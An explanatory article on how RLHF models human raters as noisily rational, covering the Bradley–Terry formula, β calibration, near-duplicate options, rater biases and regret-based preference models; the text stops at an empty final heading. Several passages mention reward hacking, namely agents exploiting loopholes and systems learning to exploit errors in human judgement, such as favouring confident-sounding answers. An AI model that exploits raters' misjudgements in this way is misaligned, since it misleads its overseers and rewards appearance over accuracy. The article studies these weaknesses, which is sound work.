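# Rationality assumptions about human raters and overseers in AI feedback

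## What a rater's choice is taken to reveal

Developers use human judgements to help train and supervise AI systems such as chatbots. Nobody has written down a complete rule for what makes an answer helpful or honest, so developers ask people which of two answers from a system is better and adjust the system accordingly. The best-known way of doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second AI model learns to predict which answers people will choose, and the first is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. The people who compare or score answers are called raters, or in many papers annotators or labelers. An overseer is anyone who judges, approves or stops an AI system's work, in training or in use, so a rater is one kind of overseer.

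To turn a rater's choice between two answers into a score, developers need to assume something about how people choose. They usually assume that a rater has a single scale of value, picks the answer that ranks higher on it, and errs only at random. Researchers disagree about how much harm this simplification does and what, if anything, should replace it.

### One comparison

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen while on blood-pressure tablets, and a rater is shown two replies from the same model. Reply A explains in four paragraphs that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys, and suggests alternatives. Reply B advises asking a pharmacist, in two friendly sentences. The rater, who has a page of company instructions about what to favour, clicks on A and goes on to the next item.

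Projects collect raters' judgements in different ways. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes projects in which raters ranked a group of replies, scored six or more replies from 1 to 5 before ranking them all, or chose between two. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters found through Prolific, an online recruitment service. Raters saw one item at a time and reported their confidence on a five-point scale, and the platform recorded how long each item took. Three people rated each item, and the most common answer counted as the group's. Most items had a right answer, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which both people and AI models make mistakes. Without AI help, the groups matched the reference answer on 62.5% of items.

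### From the click to the trained model

When a rater chooses reply A over reply B, developers record the question, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. Lambert and colleagues point out that developers often keep nothing else. The rater's reason is then lost, so the record is the same whether the rater found A slightly better or found B dangerous.

Developers train a reward model on many thousands of such records so that it can give any reply a single score. The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a small added part that outputs a score instead of words. Training adjusts it until chosen replies tend to score higher than rejected ones. The model the developers want to improve then writes replies to new prompts. The reward model scores each complete reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model being improved towards replies that score well. Raters don't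 need to read these new replies. Because the same reward model scores replies on every topic, a few choices about ibuprofen can affect the scores of answers about tax law or grief.

Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describes this as a pipeline from elicited judgements to learned objectives to optimised policies, where a policy is the trained model's way of responding. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It makes the same assumption about how people choose, and Shi and colleagues note that it also depends on people judging accurately.

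Learning from preferences is older than chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. Until then, designers normally had to write the reward by hand, and software agents often exploited loopholes in it, for instance by quitting a game early to avoid losing points. Comparisons seemed to offer a way around this, because people find them much easier to give than demonstrations and can recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it. But the survey also reports a concern that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement, much as earlier agents exploited loopholes in hand-written rewards.

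In the studies that Lambert and colleagues reviewed in 2023, reward models agreed with people on roughly 60 to 75% of comparisons. Developers therefore need a way to explain the remaining choices, and the standard formula provides one.

### The formula

The noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability that a rater picks A over B:

P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

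Here r(A) and r(B) are the latent rewards of the two replies, meaning their positions on the unobserved scale of value that the rater's choices supposedly reflect. The reward gap is r(A) − r(B). The rationality parameter β expresses how reliably the rater picks the better reply. At β = 0 the rater is equally likely to pick either one, and as β grows the rater picks the better one almost every time. The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this model of choice between two options the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper.

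The chance that a rater picks the better reply then depends on the gap and on β as follows.

| Reward gap | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |

If 73 of 100 raters prefer reply A, a developer who takes β to be 1 will infer a gap of 1 between the replies, while a developer who takes it to be 0.5 will infer a gap of 2. The probability depends only on β multiplied by the gap, so it's impossible to tell from the votes alone which developer is right.

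In practice developers usually leave β out, which amounts to setting it at 1 for everybody. For each record they compute a loss, a penalty that training tries to make small:

loss = log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

If the reward model puts the chosen reply 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts the chosen reply 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31. With 73 votes for A and 27 for B, the average loss is smallest when A's score is about 1 point above B's. (Lambert and colleagues print the formula with the two scores the other way round, which would train the reward model to prefer rejected replies.)

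The choice of β hardly matters if one value holds for every rater and topic, because changing it scales every reward gap by the same factor and leaves the rankings unchanged. Using a single value causes errors when raters are more reliable on some kinds of question than on others. Suppose raters judge warmth well, with β at 1, but judge medical accuracy less well, with β at 0.5, because few have medical training. In one batch the replies differ only in warmth, and 73% of raters pick the warmer reply. In another they differ only in accuracy, and 73% pick the more accurate one. The true gaps are 1 and 2, but a reward model fitted with β = 1 throughout assigns a gap of 1 to both. It therefore scores the loss in accuracy as fully offset by the gain in warmth, although the accuracy was worth twice as much on the raters' own scale.

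### What has to be true of the rater

A developer who uses this short formula makes many assumptions that are easy to miss. Lambert and colleagues numbered the premises behind RLHF and separated those with some backing in academic theory from those that are merely common practice. Their first premise is that "human preferences and goals exist". Five conditions matter for the choice formula itself, and a real rater could violate any one of them while meeting the others.

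A rater's choice can reveal a preference only if the preference exists. Both r(A) and r(B) must already have values when the rater clicks, even if the rater had never thought about ibuprofen before the task appeared. But a rater with no opinion still has to click on something. The formula can represent indifference as a gap of zero, which gives each reply a 50% chance of being chosen, but it can't distinguish a rater who weighed the replies and found them equally good from one who never formed a view. According to Lambert and colleagues, some behavioural economists go further and doubt that preferences exist as such, treating the word as a convenient label for a mixture of psychological dispositions, perceived norms, duties and legal constraints.

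The preference also has to lie on one scale. If reply A is more informative and reply B is kinder, r has to convert both qualities into the same units. The theoretical justification comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number. People may not meet these conditions. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that there is no universal scale of value and that people face values without a common measure in everyday choices, not just in tragic dilemmas. The single scale does give a testable prediction, because gaps in r add up. At β = 1, if 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to some reply C, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and 88%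 should prefer A to C. If most raters prefer C to A, no assignment of numbers to the three replies will fit.

All raters have to share that scale, because developers normally fit one reward model to everyone's choices. The 73 votes for reply A might come from 100 people who all mildly prefer A and sometimes choose B by mistake, or from 73 people who would always choose A and 27 who would always choose B, perhaps because they are tired of long chatbot answers. The formula gives the same result in both cases, so it counts the consistent minority in the second as noise. Researchers use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is invisible to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. Halpern sees combining many people's judgements as a problem for social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. Results from that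 field identify conditions under which alignment methods provably violate properties that people would want from a fair procedure.

A rater's errors must depend only on the reward gap, so two pairs of replies with the same gap must produce the same rate of mistakes, whatever the replies' length, their order on the screen or the time of day. Psychologists find this condition the hardest to accept. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list well-documented distortions that they expect to find in human feedback too. An irrelevant third option can shift people's preference between two others. A number seen earlier pulls later estimates towards it. People often stop looking once they have found something good enough. Each of these distortions pushes many people in the same direction, so the errors aren't random.

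Experimental evidence also suggests that the link from people's values to their choices can be changed without changing the values. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways to make people's answers fit the formula its algorithm used: showing them the quantities the formula depends on, training them to follow it, and rewording the question. Each had a significant effect. This is useful to anyone designing a rating task, but it also means that ordinary raters, without such help, were following some other rule. A mismatch between the assumed link from values to choices and the real one is called misspecification.

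Finally, the answer has to be sincere, meaning that the rater reports a position on their own scale. But raters work under instructions and for money. Lambert and colleagues ask whether professional crowd workers who are told which preferences to apply follow the instructions or their own values, and a recorded click doesn't show which. It also doesn't show how much effort the rater made. Shi and colleagues paid 15 dollars for a session that they expected to last an hour. Under this common arrangement, a person who finishes in half the time doubles their hourly wage.

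Even if all five conditions hold, it remains unclear whether r measures how much the rater likes a reply or how good the reply is. For example, a rater who picks the friendlier of two false replies may have reported a preference accurately but failed as a judge of fact. RLHF makes strong assumptions about both, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), including that raters recognise good performance and that reward models faithfully represent what raters prefer. Shi and colleagues' suite of tasks includes both kinds of question. One dataset has 800 pairs of replies and uses the original participants' preferences as the reference answers, while another has factual questions with an answer key.

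### Thin and thick models of agency

Philosophers distinguish thin and thick models of agency, which helps describe what the formula leaves out. A thin model describes a person as consistently maximising one quantity, without specifying what the person values or why. A thick model adds the person's reasons, roles, norms and several distinct values. Under a thick model, two people who make the same choice may have done different things.

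The choice formula is thin, in that it leaves out the rater's reasons for choosing. Its defenders mostly accept this and value it as an approximation that extracts a usable signal from imperfect choices. A thick account would include those reasons. For example, a rater who chose reply A might have been following a company rule that puts thoroughness first, but would have sent reply B to a frightened relative. A critic who favors a thicker model would want training to take this difference into account, since frightened people will use the chatbot too.

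### Where human judgement enters in late 2026

Pairwise comparison is now one of several uses of human judgement. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and its July report on Claude Opus 5 still include sections on crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes part of that model's better alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. A grader may be a person, a reward model fitted to people's choices, or another AI model working from written criteria.

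With written criteria, people exercise their judgement before any outputs are compared. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* explains that in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, people write a "constitution", a set of rules for desired behaviour, and an AI evaluator compares outputs against it. No human chooses between the outputs, but people have already decided whether the rules should favour thoroughness or brevity, and that decision governs every comparison the evaluator makes.

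*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a method for turning experts' reasoning into written standards that AI judges can apply continuously. The method was first tested on AI reporting of the news, where the judges assessed the quality of cited sources and the neutrality of responses. Calibrated judges matched the consensus of human experts and did much better than uncalibrated ones. This result is useful, but the test measures accuracy by agreement with experts, so any bias the experts share would pass into the judges and count as accuracy.

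Overseers of AI agents, which browse the internet, run code and take other actions on a user's behalf, often approve or refuse proposed actions. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that monitoring can detect concerning behaviour by an agent and trigger either automated safeguards or human review. One can extend the choice formula to approval decisions by treating "do nothing" as B. Under the formula, the overseer then approves more often the further the action's latent reward exceeds that of doing nothing. The same assumptions still apply, including that a tired reviewer at the end of a long queue errs no more than a fresh one on an equally close decision.

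Human choices are also used, still mostly in experiments, for scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda includes the question of whether people could judge a debate in which one copy of a strong AI model points out the flaws in another copy's argument. AISI describes the aim as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable. The judge still chooses between two options, and someone still has to interpret that choice.

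Shi and colleagues say that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", and cite a paper from AISI that makes the case at length. There, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that human judgements are critical at every stage of alignment training, from the selection of data to the supervision of systems at work, and that researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social properties of those judgements. They single out five bottlenecks in the supervision that people provide:

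- people's judgements are biased and shift with the context
- people hold different values and dispute them
- people can attend to only so much, and get through only so much work
- people can do only so much counterfactual reasoning
- people can verify only what their own expertise covers

Some of these conflict with conditions in the formula. Biased and context-sensitive judgement conflicts with the condition that errors depend only on the reward gap, and plural values conflict with the condition that all raters share a scale. Attention is limited partly because AI systems produce more than people can read. Limited attention also affects the quality of judgements, which a developer could partly represent with a lower β for hurried raters. Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened otherwise. An overseer who approves an agent's plan needs some idea of what the agent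 would have done under another plan, but the screen may show only one plan.

Of the five limits, a rater's lack of the expertise needed to verify a reply is the hardest to express in the formula. A rater who can't tell whether a program will run by reading it may judge the reply by how it sounds. AISI lists tone, confidence and crispness among the surface features that non-experts can use to judge whether an expert is trustworthy. Such raters may well agree with one another. If 95 of 100 prefer the more confident reply, a reward model fitted with β = 1 scores that reply about 3 points higher, whether or not the program runs.

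## The case for treating raters as noisily rational

Researchers can use the noisily rational model without believing that raters choose this way. They argue that it assumes very little beyond what a developer already knows about a rater and that it turns inconsistent choices into usable training data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes the model and calls for richer ones, but still credits it with useful practical properties and theoretical appeal.

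### Two derivations

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) starts from a person who settles for a good enough option. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people satisfice, meaning that they take an option that passes some threshold instead of searching for the best one. The paper expresses this as a single condition, that the average reward of the person's choices is ε below the best available.

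Many patterns of choice meet that condition. Suppose a rater chooses repeatedly among three replies worth 2, 1 and 0, and the chosen replies are worth 1.58 on average. The rater might pick the best reply 79% of the time and the worst 21%, and never touch the middle one. Or the rater might pick the best 58% of the time and the middle one 42%. To favour either pattern, a developer would need some further fact about the rater. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the most spread-out set of probabilities that fits the known facts, which here is 67%, 24% and 9%. Those are the noisily rational probabilities at β = 1, from the general form of the choice formula:

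P(option) = e^(β r(option)) / (sum of e^(β r) over all the options)

Each ε corresponds to one β, and the smaller the shortfall, the larger β.

With only two replies, the average reward already fixes the probabilities, so maximum entropy adds nothing. But if a developer knows only the average shortfall across a batch of comparisons, maximum entropy gives every pair the same β. This supports using one β for everybody, but only if the developer has no idea where raters are less reliable. By the same principle, a developer who knows that raters judge medical accuracy badly should include that knowledge in the model.

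The other derivation assumes that, when choosing, the rater perceives the value of each reply with some random error and picks the reply that seems better. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that the formula follows if the errors are independent and come from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Larger errors correspond to a smaller β.

One reason to assume Gumbel errors is a 1977 proof by John Yellott, which Pitis (2026) cites in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. With three or more options and independent errors drawn from the same distribution, only Gumbel errors guarantee that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. With two options, as Pitis points out, this property doesn't single out any particular curve, so the usual RLHF comparison gives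 no theoretical reason to insist on Gumbel errors. The choice also makes little practical difference. If the errors follow an ordinary bell curve that also gives 73% at a reward gap of 1, the better reply wins 89% of the time at a gap of 2 and 97% at a gap of 3, compared with 88% and 95% under the formula.

The random part can come from differences in taste rather than error. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of dinner recipes. Each recipe has a basic appeal, each person adds a private taste for it, and everyone picks their favourite. The percentage of people choosing each recipe matches the formula exactly, even though nobody makes a mistake.

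Pitis lists several other derivations of the same formula, including one based on limited attention, and takes their convergence as evidence that the formula is structurally important. That is a fair point about the mathematics, but it is weak evidence about raters, since Pitis offers these axioms as a guide to how an artificial agent should choose, and a tired rater may satisfy none of them.

### One formula for many kinds of feedback

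The model's strongest theoretical attraction is that it applies to many kinds of behaviour. Jeon and colleagues argue that most of what people do around a robot is a choice, even if nobody has laid out the options. To interpret a behaviour, a developer specifies what the person could have done instead and which robot behaviour each option stands for. Jeon and colleagues call the second step grounding. The developer can then apply the same formula.

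| Feedback | What the person could have done | What the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pick either of two behaviours | The behaviours themselves |
| Demonstration | Show any possible behaviour | The behaviours themselves |
| Correction | Push the robot's arm by any amount in any direction | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Stop command | Press the button or do nothing | Staying put from now on, or carrying on as planned |

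If people are treated as noisily rational, a stop command is evidence about their values as well as an instruction. The person chose to stop the robot rather than let it continue, so the rest of the plan was probably worse than standing still. The options a person didn't choose also matter when interpreting language. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay still.

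Since every kind of feedback is evidence about the same latent reward, a developer can combine them by multiplying probabilities. Suppose that under one theory of what a person wants, the option they chose was better than the alternative by 1, and under a second theory it was worse by 1. A comparison made with β = 1 favours the first theory by 2.7 to 1 (73% against 27%), and a stop command given with β = 2 favours it by 7.4 to 1. Together they favour it by about 20 to 1.

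Multiplying the probabilities of the two choices assumes that they are independent once the reward is fixed, which is false if the same misunderstanding caused both. The model can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that relying on an implicit set of options is risky because nobody observes it. For example, a person who hits the stop button in a panic may never have considered letting the robot finish.

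### A training signal, not a psychology

Most developers use the formula to train a reward model that scores better replies higher, not to explain raters, so they can judge it by whether it helps produce such a model. Kaufmann and colleagues say the formula is popular partly because it gives a simple expression for adjusting the scores after each choice.

For each recorded choice, that adjustment raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the other's by the probability that the reward model had assigned to the opposite choice. When the two scores are level, every vote moves each score by 0.5. Once reply A is 1 point ahead, a vote for A moves them by only 0.27, while a vote for B moves them back by 0.73. With 73 votes for A and 27 for B, these changes cancel out at that lead and the scores stop moving.

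If we instead treated raters as perfect, every vote for A would require A to score at least as high as B, and a single vote for B would require the reverse. The two replies would have to tie, whatever the other 98 raters thought. Contradictory votes are normal even among experts. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a project on summarising text in which the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. There, throwing out low-confidence choices generally didn't improve the reward model, which suggests that even hesitant votes carry some information.

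By this standard, the formula can be wrong in detail and still be adequate. It ranks two replies correctly as long as the better one gets more than half the votes, whatever the exact shape of the curve. Its estimate of the gap between them is less reliable, and the size of that gap matters whenever training trades one quality against another, such as warmth against accuracy. The defence fails when most raters make the same mistake, like the 95 out of 100 who preferred the more confident reply.

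### Estimating β for each kind of feedback

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, asked whether it helps to measure β instead of leaving it at 1. They used a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where each colour is worth a certain number of points and a learning algorithm infers the points from human feedback in the form of demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands.

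In an initial calibration phase, a simulated person pursued four known sets of points and gave five pieces of feedback on each, and the researchers chose the β that made this feedback most probable. The algorithm then used that β to infer an unknown set of points from five new pieces of feedback. When the simulated person was very noisy, the algorithm did much better with the fitted β than with the default of 1, and nearly as well as with the true β.

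A harder test used simulated people whose errors were systematic, so no value of β described them correctly. Fitting β still helped with short-sighted people and with people who focused on the most intense moment of an experience. For a person with both biases, the default β lost 37% of the achievable improvement over random behaviour, the fitted β lost 11%, and an algorithm with a perfect model of the biases lost 5%. This is good evidence for the instrumental argument, because a false model with a fitted β recovered most of what the true model could. But fitting β did nothing for people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. When that bias was strong, their behaviour matched every candidate set of points about equally badly.

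The researchers also ran a small study with seven people. Comparisons were easy, and participants had unlimited time to make them. Demonstrations were deliberately awkward, because the grid ran at six moves a second and the marker kept sliding whenever a participant hesitated. Fitting β significantly improved learning from demonstrations but made no significant difference for comparisons, where people were already close to optimal. The benefit was particularly large when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. The sample was very small, though, and all the participants were trying to score points displayed on a screen, so their β measured how well they carried out a known goal. A rater comparing two replies to a grieving user also has to work out what the goal is.

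Ghosal and colleagues found that guessing β too high does more harm than guessing it too low. This is because the probability of a correct choice can't exceed 100%, while the probability of a mistake can fall towards zero. Suppose a person picks an option whose true reward is 1 lower than the alternative's. Under the true reward, this mistake has a probability of 27% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 5, so assuming β = 5 cuts the support for the true reward about fortyfold. If the person picks the better option instead, the same change in β raises the probability only from 73% to 99%. An algorithm that assumes too high a β therefore becomes confident in whatever reward would make the person's mistakes look like correct choices.

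A low guess for β also causes problems when the algorithm chooses which feedback to request. Jeon and colleagues found demonstrations more informative at first and comparisons better for fine-tuning later. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order depends on β, and that comparisons are more informative when people are unreliable. In one simulation, β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, so an algorithm that assumed 1 for both could not determine which to request.

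### No known reward to calibrate against

Ghosal and colleagues could meaningfully call a β too high or too low because they had fixed the scale of the rewards in advance. Reward models for chatbots have no fixed scale, and Pitis concludes that any claim about the right β is meaningless without one.

This also limits the advice to guess low. A lower β makes an algorithm trust each choice less when the size of the rewards is fixed, but it spreads the scores further apart when their scale can vary freely. A developer who cautiously lowered β for medical questions, and was wrong about the raters, would then give those questions too much weight.

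Calibration would settle the matter if it were possible. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes researchers can make a person adopt a given reward function, which Kaufmann and colleagues consider infeasible for most tasks. A researcher can tell a volunteer that red tiles are worth five points, but can't give a comparable instruction for rating advice about grief.

Some methods give partial information about β. If nurses and lay raters judge the same pairs of replies, and 88% of nurses but 73% of lay raters prefer the same reply, the nurses' β is twice as high, provided that both groups share one scale of value. Lay raters who cared more about brevity could produce the same figures. Questions with an answer key, like some of those Shi and colleagues used, show how often raters are right, but not how much better the right answer is or how reliable the same people are on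 matters of taste. Some researchers instead adjust β where they detect a bias, and theorists have studied how far a wrong choice model can distort the inferred reward, but neither approach determines β from the choices alone.

### Near-duplicate options

The other weak point appears when there are more than two options. Suppose replies A and B have equal reward, so each gets half the choices. Now add a copy of A with two words changed. The formula gives each of the three replies a third of the choices, so the two versions of A together get two thirds. But a rater who preferred B has no reason to switch just because A now comes in two wordings. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, as *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) recounts. In Pitis's version for language models, ten paraphrases of one reply and one different reply all have equal value, so the formula gives the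 paraphrases 91% of the choices.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested the prediction on people recruited online. One group chose between a path to the left of an obstacle and an equally long path to the right, and 47.5% went left. Another group chose between the same left path and three similar paths on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the noisily rational model predicts that 23% of the second group will go left, but 41% did. Bobu and colleagues' model, which discounts options that resemble one another, predicted 47.5%. The second group had only 37 people, so the result doesn't show that extra similar paths have no effect, but it is evidence against an effect as large as the noisily rational model predicts.

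For RLHF, the damage depends on the format of the question. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate raters choosing among answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, then trained reward models on the choices. About 70% of the choices went to GPT-4's informative answers over GPT-3.5's short ones. When each question offered one answer of each kind, the reward model agreed with the raters on about 70% of test pairs. With three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, its accuracy fell below 50%, because the three similar answers split 70% of the choices and get about 23% each, while the short answer gets 30% and so looks like the best of the four.

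The ordinary practice of asking about two replies at a time avoids this within each comparison, but copies can still pile up across a dataset. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard way of fitting rewards is sensitive to near-copies and proposes giving similar answers less weight. The problem is worse for demonstrations, which had seemed one of the formula's most impressive applications, because the options include every possible path and almost every path has countless near-copies.

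Defenders can fix this and still treat raters as noisy maximisers. In the economist Daniel McFadden's 1978 nested logit model, people first choose a group of similar options and then choose within it. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* describes a method that detects redundant options automatically by comparing a model's internal representations of them. But when Bobu and colleagues pooled demonstrations from 12 people, their similarity-aware model gave less consistent results than the standard one. Someone also has to decide what counts as a copy, and two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" can have opposite meanings.

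## The case for modelling raters' mistakes

Some critics of the noisily rational model agree with its defenders that raters have a latent reward, but disagree about how to model raters' mistakes. Psychologists have already described ways in which people depart from their own values, so these critics want the model of the rater to include those departures instead of treating them as noise.

Suppose raters give the longer of two replies a bonus of 1 point beyond its real worth. If 88% of them choose a long reply over a short one, a developer who assumes random error and β = 1 will infer that the long reply is worth 2 points more. A developer who knows about the bonus will subtract it and infer a difference of 1 point. Collecting more votes won't correct the first estimate, because the bonus affects every vote.

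Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. Even if we know that this person only wants a short walk, the noisily rational model treats each detour as an independent mistake and still predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole habits instead of single trips. Habits that better serve the person's goal start out more probable, and each day's walk raises the probability of the habits that fit it. After four days, their model predicts route A. In a cooperative cooking game, it predicted people's moves far better than the noisily rational model did, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. But Laidlaw and Dragan supplied the goal of the game, so this result doesn't yet show that their model can infer people's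 values from their behaviour.

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) call for models of raters that differ between people, depend on the setting and change over time, as a rater's knowledge and energy do. They concede that researchers use simple models mainly to keep learning tractable, and that realistic ones will probably make it harder. Extra detail is therefore worth adding only if its benefits outweigh that difficulty.

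### What a known bias reveals

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tried to measure how much there is to gain from modelling people's mistakes. They used simulated people, because researchers can't assign a bias to a real person or check an inferred reward against what that person values. They started with the Bellman equation, the standard method for planning. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over the possible outcomes, and the planner picks the action with the highest value. They then altered one part of this method at a time.

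| Part altered | How the simulated person behaves |
|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Picks better actions more often, as in the noisily rational model |
| Chances of each outcome | Overestimates their control over chance, or expects good (or bad) outcomes too often |
| Size of rewards | Feels losses and gains unequally, and large amounts less than proportionally |
| Adding rewards over time | Cares about the most intense moment, not the total |
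| Discounting the future | Looks only a few steps ahead, or discounts the near future steeply and the distant future gently |

An algorithm then used each simulated person's actions in small random environments to estimate which of 64 possible reward functions they had. When the algorithm was given the exact bias, every kind of irrationality except the distorted view of gains and losses had at least one strength at which it learned more than from a rational person. The researchers had expected it to learn most from perfectly rational people.

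Behaviour is informative only if it varies with what the person wants. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of values, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the algorithm learned almost nothing about which set the driver held. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged, unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they went off the road to overtake. Watching the short-sighted driver gave the algorithm about as much information as narrowing four equally likely possibilities to two.

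When comparing replies, a rater who never errs picks the better one every time, whether it is slightly better or far better, so their choices show which reply is better but not by how much. A noisily rational rater makes more mistakes when the replies are closer in quality, so the rate of mistakes shows the size of the gap. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases perfectly rational choices carry no information about the reward, while noisily rational choices identify it completely.

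The gains disappear if the algorithm has the wrong model of the person. When Chan and colleagues' algorithm treated everyone as noisily rational with β = 10, this mistake harmed its inferences far more than any correctly modelled bias did. In some cases the algorithm would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person in a grid world walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The algorithm infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

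In many cases, an algorithm with an inexact model of the bias still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This was true when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, and when it assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness.

Part of the damage may have come from fixing β at 10 rather than from leaving out the bias, since Ghosal and colleagues undid much of the damage from short-sightedness by fitting β. But fitting β didn't help with their over-optimistic people, and optimism was the most informative bias in Chan and colleagues' random environments when the algorithm modelled it correctly. This is a good reason to model at least some biases explicitly. It's harder to do with real raters, who have several biases at once that aren't known in advance, and there is a proof that we can't distinguish biases from values by observing choices unless we make further assumptions.

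### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Sometimes a rater only seems to make mistakes because the developer has misunderstood what the rater is judging. When people compare short clips of a robot or a game character, developers usually assume that they add up the rewards earned in each clip, a sum called the partial return, and tend to prefer the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best available course of action. They call this shortfall regret. If chance plays no part in what happens, it is

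regret = V(start) − (rewards during the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward anyone could still earn from that position. The usual choice formula then applies, with lower regret in place of higher reward:

P(A over B) = logistic(regret(B) − regret(A))

For example, a delivery van that starts five steps from its destination and loses 1 point per step until it arrives has a V(start) of −5. In clip A, it drives two steps towards the destination, losing 2 points and ending where V is −3, so its regret is 0. In clip B, it drives two steps away, losing the same 2 points and ending where V is −7, so its regret is 4. Because the partial returns are equal, the partial-return model predicts that people will split evenly between the clips. The regret model predicts that 98% will choose clip A.

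Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices made according to regret always contains enough information to recover the best behaviour, whereas choices made according to partial return sometimes don't. Suppose the van gained 1 point per step instead of losing 1. The totals for all clips of the same length would rise equally, so people judging by partial return would make the same choices between them as before, but the best plan would now be to drive around forever.

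The researchers then tested both models on people. They recruited participants online, taught them the point values in a delivery game, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model gave participants' actual choices an average probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin toss. (These are geometric means, calculated from the losses that Knox and colleagues report.) This modest improvement mattered most when data was scarce, where the regret model more often produced near-optimal driving, while with larger samples both models always did.

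The regret model makes its own strong assumption that raters can recognise the best course of action when they see it. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less true where raters lack expertise. The model also makes little difference to ordinary chatbot training, because developers usually treat a whole reply as a single step. It could matter more for AI agents that work through long tasks. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many projects train on real people's choices while assuming partial return. If people really judge by regret, the "reward" these projects learn is a measure of how good each decision was.

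### Changing the raters to fit the model

People seem able to judge either outcomes or decisions, so a developer could choose a preference model and then teach raters to follow it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three interventions, all using similar delivery games, and the results were uneven.

Showing people each clip's total or regret clearly moved them towards that quantity, with about 40 people in each group. But nobody could do this in practice, because calculating either number requires the reward that training is supposed to discover. Teaching people to work out the number themselves also worked within the same game, with ten people per group, but only the lessons on totals carried over to a new game. The researchers suspect fatigue, since people in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating.

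Rewording the question took less effort but had a weaker effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted people slightly towards totals. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, perhaps because people already leaned towards regret when asked which path they preferred. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to draw attention to where a path ended up made people judge the quality of the decisions instead.

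Getting raters to follow a rule more closely didn't always improve the learned reward either. People trained to compare totals did so faithfully, but the algorithm learned a worse reward from them than from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity in partial return that Knox and colleagues had identified, which remains even when raters follow the rule perfectly.

This is hard to apply to chatbots because nobody can assign raters a known reward, which also makes β hard to calibrate. A developer who tries to teach raters how to compare replies may therefore end up teaching them what to value.

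### What raters believe the AI can do

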